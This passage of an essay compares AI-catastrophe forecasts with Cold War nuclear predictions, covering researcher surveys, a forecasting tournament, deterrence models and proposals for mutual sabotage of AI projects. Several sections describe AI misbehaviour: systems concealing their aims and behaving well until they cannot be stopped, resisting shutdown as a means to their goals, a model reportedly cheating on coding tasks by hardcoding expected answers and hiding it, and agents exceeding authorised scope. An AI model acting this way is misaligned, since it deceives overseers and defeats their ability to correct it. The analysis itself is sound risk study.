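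Snow's "certainty" and Morgenthau's "ineluctably" look like typical examples of this overconfidence. But the 15 per cent figure is just as much a problem for anyone who calls AI catastrophe impossible, since confident reassurance also failed often. Tetlock mostly asked about the next ten years or less, and about matters with long histories, such as elections, economic growth and borders. His results are a good reason to distrust experts who are sure what governments will do, but a much weaker reason to distrust experts who predict how a new kind of machine will behave.

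### What a forecast of AI catastrophe requires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger from AI into steps, so we can see what kind of knowledge each one needs. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar lists his first four steps and the probability he gave each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
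| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% | Technology |
| Builders have strong incentives to make and deploy them | 80% | Business and government |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | Technology |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Both |

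Multiplying the four gives about 13.5 per cent. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe lower, at 5 per cent, because he thought many such failures would not lead to one.

An AI researcher is well placed to judge the first and third steps. If good technical evidence cut the probability of the third from 40 to 10 per cent, the product would fall to 3.4 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if an expert on regulation showed that the probability of the second step was 20 per cent, not 80, so neither expert can settle the matter alone.

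Much of the argument is economic. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that people may voluntarily hand decisions to AI because firms that keep slower humans in charge will lose to firms that don't. They observe that economists often take a middle position, holding that both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are greatly exaggerated, but they are more worried themselves.

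Human extinction also raises questions of biology, because many scenarios involve an engineered virus. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News asked about this with Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science. He thought a lethal design would probably fail in practice, because the temperature, the sequence and the order of assembly all have to be right. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, answered that a much cleverer system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. When a computer scientist without Xing's training says that AI could kill everyone with a virus, the claim resembles a physicist's prediction of war, because the speaker understands the tool better than the event.

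AI researchers have one advantage over the physicists, because whether an AI system stays under control is partly an engineering question, whereas whether a bomb went off in war depended on people. But the physicists of 1960 were describing weapons that governments had already tested, while AI researchers are describing systems that nobody has built.

AI experts disagree widely about the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided over whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway growth in capability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who puts it at effectively zero. Physicists who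 understood the bomb disagreed much less about what it would do to a city.

### What AI researchers say

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes, Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 50 per cent. The number of signatories therefore shows only that many prominent people take the risk seriously.

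Individual signatories and their colleagues have estimated the risk. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going very badly wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no time limit. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano gives no figure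 but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

A list of striking quotations has the same weakness as Mueller's collection, because reporters seek out people with something alarming to say. Surveys are better because they also count people who are not alarmed. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed the answers of 1,580.

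In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

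The doubling of the median since 2023 exaggerates the change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the same question as 16.2 per cent, so the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their answers.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reporting the 2023 survey, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the latest survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year when machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. A difference of a few percentage points means little when a change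 of wording can move an answer by 56 years.

Only about one in ten of the researchers invited responded, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These optimists could be more or less worried about catastrophe than other researchers, so it is unclear which way their over-representation would skew the results. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used.

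A self-selected audience can give very different answers. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median attendee put the risk at around 50 per cent before the event began, although the organisers had also changed the question slightly. The survey of researchers is much better evidence than that, and better than anything quoted here from the nuclear debates of the 1950s and 1960s. It shows that moderate alarm is common among ordinary AI researchers, not just a few famous ones.

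Most of those researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. About 46 per cent told AI Impacts that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83 per cent said the same of AI that helps to spread false information. Portfolio also describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. A person can believe there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction and still worry more about other things.

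They also disagree about what to do. In a December 2024 survey, 34 per cent thought faster development would be best over the next five years, and another 34 per cent thought slower development would be. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that opinion has shifted.

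Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, about one in ten of those he had emailed, to find out why the experts disagree. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought those risks were generally overstated.

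The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain these ideas better. But the correlation alone doesn't show that sceptics would change their minds if they read more, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of his sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme to which he belonged. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

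Other surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. These probabilities can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction, just as Snow's prediction of an accidental explosion can't be compared with Morgenthau's prediction of a world war.

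### A tournament on both dangers

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields about nuclear weapons and AI, using the same definitions for both. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

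The participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and then revised their numbers over four stages. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. This encourages forecasters to understand opposing views, but it can't show whose forecasts are accurate. The table combines Hadshar's figures for AI with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for nuclear weapons.

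| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The 0.38 per cent that The Irish Times cited is therefore only the superforecasters' median. The AI specialists' figure was about eight times as high.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Decades without nuclear war had not persuaded them that the nuclear danger was negligible, and they did not dismiss AI as another false alarm.

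The specialists also feared extinction from nuclear weapons more than the superforecasters did, as they did with AI. Their probability of extinction was about 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and 7.9 times for AI. For catastrophe, the ratios were further apart, at 2 for nuclear weapons and nearly 6 for AI. The two groups probably differed more on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe partly because no war has tested whether nuclear weapons could end the species, which left them less evidence to constrain their estimates. The Institute similarly suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

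Specialist knowledge made little difference to the nuclear estimates. The median estimate for a catastrophe was 8 per cent among both the 13 nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields. Tetlock would have expected that result. With only 13 specialists, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than facts about nuclear weapons explains the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

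General outlook may be part of the explanation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This supports the alarm-bias version of the sceptics' argument, because if we can partly guess people's views of AI from their views of the bomb, those views don't come entirely from knowledge of AI. But the same reasoning applies to people who give low estimates for every danger. They may be calm by temperament or trust governments to cope.

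The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. He suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. The organisers hoped that debate would bring the sides closer to agreement, but few participants changed their minds.

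*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scores 38 of the short-range questions that have now resolved. On four questions about AI progress, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred, but the AI specialists had given the actual results a higher average probability (24.6 per cent) than the superforecasters had (9.7 per cent). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

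The Olympiad result does not show that the specialists are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the Institute found no significant link between a participant's short-range accuracy and their view of any long-term risk. The Olympiad result is relevant to Carlsmith's first step, about what people can build, but it provides little evidence about whether systems will seek power, and even less about whether governments would stop them.

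The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen, so they did not underestimate every technology. Their individual forecasts were also no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change. That rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would have been right about nuclear war in every year since 1945, but it can never predict the first occurrence of anything.

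Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates of AI risk than experts do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent and the median expert at 62. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely a serious accident is to lead to human extinction, and neither has any cases of that to learn from.

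### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Sceptics often explain the warnings by the motives of the people who give them. One obvious motive is attention, and Pinker's point that people respect those who seem grave suggests another. The builders of a technology may also feel guilty about it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin", and Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. Builders may also find it exciting to have made something that could end the world.

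For AI companies, alarm can also be advertising, because warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is powerful. Coxon anticipated this charge when he resigned. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he insists that his former colleagues' fear is "not a marketing stunt". He says that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. However, this is one man's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it.

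Safety researchers are similarly suspected of exaggerating the danger to attract funding. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that there are few such researchers, and that humanity would be better off if safety proved easy and they all lost their jobs. That may be a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't answer the charge, because researchers can have a financial interest in exaggerating a danger that is worth studying.

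AI companies also have reason to play down the danger, because their sales and their employees' wealth depend on governments letting them continue. The people responsible for nuclear weapons had a similar incentive. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, told senators in 1945 that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die". But military officials who played down the dangers of their own weapons could also gain from exaggerating the enemy's, as American alarmists did around 1960 when they warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

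Many forecasters in both periods also had a remedy to promote. Russell argued for world government and Schell for abolition, and *An International Agreement* quotes its alarming estimates while arguing for a halt to AI development. One team in the tournament noticed that most nuclear winter research also seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. But the team couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models to the campaigning. Someone who honestly concluded that a technology was about to kill everyone would surely campaign against it.

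Experts' motives are more useful for comparing pieces of evidence than for dismissing them all. A company's leader gives up little by signing a statement, especially if the company carries on as before. Resigning from a well-paid job is a bigger sacrifice and so stronger evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be mistaken. The AI Impacts respondents got neither fame nor funding from their individual answers, yet half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A desire for attention can't easily explain those answers, but a mood shared across the profession might.

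### What "unprecedented" does to a forecast

Hinton qualified his 10 per cent figure by telling the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He was concerned because people had never before created beings that might become cleverer than themselves. Cold War writers made a similar argument about a weapon that could destroy civilisation in an afternoon. In both cases, the claimed lack of precedent makes it as hard to say that the danger is large as that it is small.

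Some of the tournament's forecasters used a statistical shortcut, the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* years, and the annual risk was constant, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 3/*n*. With no nuclear war in 77 years, the limit is 3/77, or about 4 per cent a year. In 1950, after only five years without nuclear war, the same rule would have given Russell a limit of 3/5, or 60 per cent a year, which is too high to count against his forecast. Most of the record that now counts against the boldest Cold War forecasts came after they were made.

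There are still no observations of an AI system able to overpower humanity. The years in which much weaker systems failed to overpower humanity can't substitute for such observations, unless someone can show that those systems had some real chance of doing it.

When there is no record to go on, the way a question is asked can affect people's estimates more than anything they know. The tournament's organisers ran an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in ten thousand, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a weaker effect among experts, who had thought about the subject before, but another reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change experts' estimates enormously.

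Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" among sceptics' mistakes. Ignorance of how advanced AI will behave is no evidence that it will behave well or badly, which supports their criticism but also counts against Yampolskiy's own estimate of 99 per cent.

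## Does it matter that nuclear war is a decision by states?

Every nuclear explosion produced by a weapon has been intentional. A nuclear war would probably begin with an order, and Cold War governments spent decades trying to influence the people who might give it. An AI catastrophe could begin without anyone ordering it. Some writers conclude that AI lacks the restraint that prevented nuclear war. Others think AI is the safer technology because its makers do not intend it to destroy anything.

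### How deterrence works

In this example, two hostile states, A and B, can each wait or strike. The illustrative numbers below show how good or bad each outcome is for each state, with 0 for peace and −100 for complete ruin. A's number comes first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −90 |
| A strikes | −90, −100 | −95, −95 |

If A strikes while B waits, B is completely ruined. But enough of B's missiles survive, in submarines or underground silos, for B to fire back, which leaves A at −90. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Because of it, each side does better by waiting as long as the other waits. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this mechanism central to how the superpowers avoided total war.

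Peace in this example depends on the −90. If A could destroy all of B's missiles on the ground, it might gain 10 by striking first, and B would have the same temptation. According to *The Nuclear Seduction*, neither superpower had a usable superiority of that kind after the Soviet Union acquired a basic arsenal in about 1960. Leaders on both sides seem to have understood that a war would probably devastate both societies, although they were "willing to risk this result on occasion".

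Even with secure missiles, A does slightly better by striking if B is certain to strike (−95 against −100). A's choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to an attack by B. Waiting is worth −100*q* on average, and striking is worth −90(1 − *q*) − 95*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.95, so A should wait unless it is about 95 per cent sure that B is attacking.

Now suppose A's first strike would destroy much of B's force, leaving A at −50 if B was waiting and −60 if B was striking too. The threshold falls to about 56 per cent. Vulnerable missiles therefore make a false alarm much more dangerous, even if neither government wants a war.

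Deterrence of this kind has five requirements:

1. The defender can identify its adversary.
2. The adversary values its own survival.
3. The defender can hurt it.
4. The adversary understands the threat.
5. The adversary knows that striking first will not save it.

Strategists disagree about how easily governments meet the requirements of deterrence. Ford (2026) describes what the theorist Keith Payne calls a "great divide" between schools of "easy" and "difficult" deterrence. The easy school thinks the requirements are simple to meet and deterrence is largely predictable. Payne puts Schelling in this school, although Schelling was also among the Harvard and MIT experts who thought some nuclear wars likely by the end of the century. The two views are compatible if deterrence is easy between two superpowers and much harder among many small nuclear states.

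### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe in at least three ways, and deterrence applies to some of them much more than others. A system might pursue its own goals and escape human control. People might misuse AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a virus. Or states might race to build powerful AI, or fight over it, and cause a disaster none of them wanted.

| Requirement | System with its own goals | People misusing AI | States racing or fighting |
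|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable adversary | Not if it conceals its aims | Sometimes | Usually |
| Values its survival | Perhaps, as a means to its goals | Most people do | Yes |
| Can be hurt | Only while people control its hardware | Yes, if the police can find them | Yes |
| Understands the threat | Probably | Usually | Yes, but may misjudge when a rival would act |
| Knows that striking first will not save it | Not if it could disable its opponents | Not if they expect to stay hidden | Not if winning the race would disarm the rival |

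Deterrence is weakest against a system with goals of its own. The obvious threat, switching it off, works only while people can do it. In the nuclear example, peace was worth 0 to both states, so each had something to protect by waiting. A system whose makers planned to replace it with one that had different goals might lose everything it valued by waiting, and the threat would then be no worse than what was going to happen anyway. Such a system would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say that a superintelligence, a machine that thinks faster and better than humanity, would not give people fair warning and time to respond.

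A government that tried to deter the builders instead would have to punish risky development before any harm occurred. A company that believes its system is safe does not expect a disaster, so a penalty for causing one has little effect on its plans. Also, no court could impose the penalty if the disaster killed everyone.

Misuse is more like ordinary crime and war. Most people and governments can be deterred from mass murder, whatever the weapon, unless they are willing to die or expect to stay hidden. Radar can often show where a missile came from, but investigators may need months to trace a virus or a cyberattack.

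Deterrence is also more likely to fail when there are more potential attackers, so deterrence that is good enough for two superpowers could fail badly against a large population. Suppose each potential attacker has an independent one in 1,000 chance of ignoring the threat. With two potential attackers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 0.2 per cent. If AI gave 1,000 people the ability to attack, it would be about 63 per cent.

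The AI scenario most like the Cold War is a contest between states, which have territory, leaders and cities to lose. The dangers of such a contest include nuclear war itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not about to start a nuclear war but is making people more likely to start one. An AI system that finds hidden submarines, for instance, could do this by making a second strike less certain. In the example above, that would lower the threshold for firing from 95 per cent towards 56.

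AI Frontiers also reports that fear of AI in nuclear decision-making contributed to the Doomsday Clock's 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. After the Cuban crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes. Its setting reflects its keepers' concern and does not measure probability, so it cannot show that 2026 is more dangerous than 1962. The nuclear record is directly relevant to this route because the feared event is also nuclear war, though the conditions that kept the peace may not last.

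### Deterrence between states over AI

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a proposal that Dan Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The three argued that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome, and would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

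Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists possible forms of sabotage, including cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed for training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, who are harder to deter than states.

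Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, rather than to punish the rival afterward as in nuclear deterrence. This is because a state that has lost the race to superintelligence may be unable to punish anybody.

The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it from racing. Suppose winning the race is worth 50 to a state, and it loses 20 if a rival wrecks its project. Racing then has a positive expected value unless rivals can find and wreck the project more than 71 per cent of the time. If winning is worth 200, they must succeed more than 91 per cent of the time.

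That reliability depends on seeing the danger in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines a similar idea that Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, published in 2023. He wanted an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, with members willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI points out that this assumes there is a stage when outsiders can detect and interrupt progress before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. A missile launch happens at a definite place and time, but a dangerous training run may look much like ordinary commercial computing, and two governments could easily disagree about whether one was under way.

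*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising because each side would slow down instead of rushing to stay ahead. But it doubts that threats could stop progress permanently, and it warns that carrying them out could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies would then face an awkward choice, because the security that protects a powerful system from theft also blocks the sabotage that is supposed to keep the peace. Wildeford also doubts that deterrence through sabotage would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

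Pinker was not writing about MAIM, but his argument that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic gives a historical reason to fear it. One of his examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. A government that bombed a data centre on suspicion could make the same mistake. Pinker also says that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly to keep that option against other supposed existential threats, including cyberattacks. A campaign of sabotage that began with hacking could therefore lead to the kind of nuclear crisis deterrence is meant to prevent.

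Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the right stabilising measures would make the threats safer. They may be right, but nobody has tested MAIM in a crisis. Even if it worked perfectly between governments, it would do little about misuse by small groups, and it could only stop a system with its own goals by preventing people from building it.

### When nobody has to choose the catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares think the people who expected nuclear war had good reasons. When the first fusion bomb exploded in 1952, centuries of appeals for peace had not stopped wars. They think the forecasters were right about what the weapons would do and wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die".

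They admit they do not know why leaders became wiser. They guess that, for the first time, everyone with the power to choose war expected to suffer personally if it broke out. Earlier rulers could send soldiers to die far away, but a nuclear war would reach the rulers' own homes, even on the stronger side. They also credit arms agreements, the hotline and decades of work by negotiators, but the evidence does not support giving these measures that much credit.

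Fear for himself restrains a leader who knows that his order will bring disaster. The head of an AI company who approves a new system may instead expect profits, fame and medical discoveries, with some chance of losing control. Suppose he values success at 50, loss of control at −100 and stopping at 0, and let *c* be the probability he assigns to losing control. Going ahead is then worth 50 − 150*c* to him, so he prefers it to stopping if *c* is below one third. A leader in the 1970s could hardly have put the chance of retaliation for an all-out nuclear attack below one third.

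Competition makes restraint even harder. If a developer is sure that a rival will otherwise build the same system with the same risk, stopping does not make him any safer. If he would also rather win than see the rival win, he does better by going ahead unless he is certain the system will cause a catastrophe.

This difference between AI and the bomb holds whether or not deterrence kept the peace, which is disputed. If Mueller is right that neither side ever wanted a major war, their reluctance was enough to prevent a deliberate one, because somebody would have had to order it. Presumably nobody at an AI company wants human extinction either, but that will not prevent it if a system can cause it without anyone's consent. The long peace is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe that nobody chose. However, the lack of a human decision as a safeguard does not show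 how likely an AI system is to go wrong.

A sceptic can reply that nuclear accidents do not require a decision, and that crews accidentally dropped, burned and sank nuclear weapons without ever causing a nuclear explosion. Perhaps careful engineering will prevent accidents with AI as well. This comparison is fairer than the one with deliberate war, but it is reassuring only if engineers understand AI systems about as well as they understood detonators. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has the knowledge or skill to make a superintelligence do what its builders want. A bomb is also passive, whereas an AI system could look for ways around its safeguards.

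Another answer is that people still have to decide to build these systems, supply them with power and connect them to the world. If leaders became convinced of the danger, they would have the same personal reason to stop as Cold War leaders had to avoid nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they cite the nuclear peace as a reason for hope. They want a treaty against building superintelligence, and they estimate that stopping would cost less than 1 per cent of what it cost the Allies to win the Second World War. They report that several elected officials have privately told them of their concern but are afraid of sounding strange. If so, some governments may be more willing to act than they appear.

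It is difficult to convince leaders of the danger from AI. Leaders in 1962 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and had watched tests of much larger bombs, but nobody can show a leader a superintelligence that has escaped control, at least not while there is still time to act.

Unlike most nuclear forecasts, the book's title is also a conditional prediction. It says what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, much as Schell wrote about what would happen if a full-scale nuclear war broke out. Schell's account was never tested because no such war happened, and a successful treaty against building superintelligence would not show that Yudkowsky and Soares had been wrong about what it would do. The failed nuclear forecasts are a better reason to doubt that people will build superintelligence regardless of the danger than to doubt the book's prediction of what would happen if they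 did.

### Machines built to be useful

Rival states built nuclear arsenals to destroy each other's cities, and the weapons would do that if they worked as intended. Companies build AI to write software, answer questions and earn money, so an AI catastrophe requires either deliberate misuse or something going wrong.

If Pinker is right that a designed mind need not share the human drive to dominate, more intelligence would make a machine better at its task without making it want to rule. He also thinks the idea of an accidental catastrophe contradicts itself, because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He implies that a system that clever would know that someone who asked for more paper clips did not want the factory to consume the planet.

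The usual reply to the point about dominance is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. A machine that manages a factory cannot meet its targets if somebody switches it off or takes away its computers, so it might resist both without wanting power for its own sake. Pinker is right about the desire to dominate, but that does not show that a machine will never seek control for another reason.

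An AI can understand an instruction without having the goal of following it, which resolves the contradiction. A dishonest accountant, for example, understands the tax code well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite users who reported in 2025 that a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was cheating on programming tasks. One of them, Andrew Marble, found that it cheated less when he swore at it, and they take this as a sign that the cheating was not mere incompetence. Another said that it had begun to hide the places where it had written the expected answers into a program. These are anecdotes and the harm was trivial, but the behavior is hard to explain as misunderstanding.

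The word "designed" is also misleading here. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot simply read its learned goals from those numbers. This process somewhat resembles evolution, but it need not produce the same rivalries and ambitions.

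Pinker could fairly reply that companies test their products and that customers will not pay for a system that ignores them. Commercial pressure should remove most open disobedience. But tests are less informative about a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it, because all the testing is done while they still can.

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, which shows that building a system to be useful does not ensure that it stays within its limits. These incidents do not show that the agents wanted power or that people could not have stopped them. An agent trying only to finish a task may break the same rule as one trying to escape control, so the rule-breaking alone does not settle the argument with Pinker.

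His argument gives some reason to think AI is less dangerous than a weapon, but its strength does not depend on whether a nuclear war happened in 1962. It also does not cover the armed forces, which want AI to use against their enemies.

### Nuclear winter as the comparison

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, the Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than a nuclear attack. Comparisons with nuclear war usually assume a sudden disaster, but Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expect AI to disrupt global systems through complex and uncertain chains of effects. They think this has already begun, with disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media that undermine a shared sense of reality. They object to treating AI as an all-or-nothing danger, a way of thinking that they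 say dates from the early Cold War, ignores what people later learned about nuclear threats, and drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race.

If they are right, deterrence would do little to help, because there may be no single attack to forbid or attacker to threaten. The lack of a nuclear war would also be a poor guide, since gradual damage can build up for years without any event that clearly proves a forecast right or wrong. But the harms they list fall far short of extinction, and showing how such harms could lead to it would take a further argument. Unlike the spread of disinformation, nuclear winter also requires somebody to start a war.

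Nuclear winter would change the payoffs in the first table. If smoke from B's burning cities ruined A's harvests, A would suffer badly from its attack even if B never fired back. A's leaders would then have a reason not to attack, provided they believed the climate models. A government that might lose control of its AI is in a similar position, because winning the race could ruin it. In both cases, leaders would hold back for this reason only if they accepted a disputed scientific prediction that they could not safely test.

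## Does it matter that AI capability keeps rising?

The nuclear danger changed over the eighty years after Nagasaki. Governments built weapons very quickly at first, then more slowly, and after the Cold War they got rid of most of them. AI capability is still growing fast. This difference affects how much we can learn from a year without a disaster in each case.

### How the arsenals grew and shrank

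The table's warhead numbers come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, an Atomic Archive reference page, and its American yields from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Warheads in the world | American warheads | Total American yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | Under 1 |
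| 1955 | 2,632 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1965 | 37,591 | 31,139 | 15,153 |
| 1975 | 47,642 | 27,519 | 7,368 |
| 1985 | 62,924 | 23,368 | 5,217 |
| 1995 | 30,114 | 10,904 | 2,362 |

Between 1955 and 1965 the number of warheads doubled about every two and a half years. If that had continued, there would have been more than seven million by 1985.

The total explosive power of the American arsenal grew even faster and stopped growing sooner. It rose from 10 megatons in 1950 to 20,491 in 1960, doubling about every eleven months, and then fell by nearly half in one year. A Department of Energy fact sheet (1993) also puts the peak at around 1960. Much of the growth came from fusion bombs. The largest that the United States ever deployed had a yield of 25 megatons (NTI, *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*), about 1,700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Lighter and weaker designs followed. From the 1960s,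 some bombs also had an adjustable yield, so planners could prepare for the same range of targets with fewer bombs.

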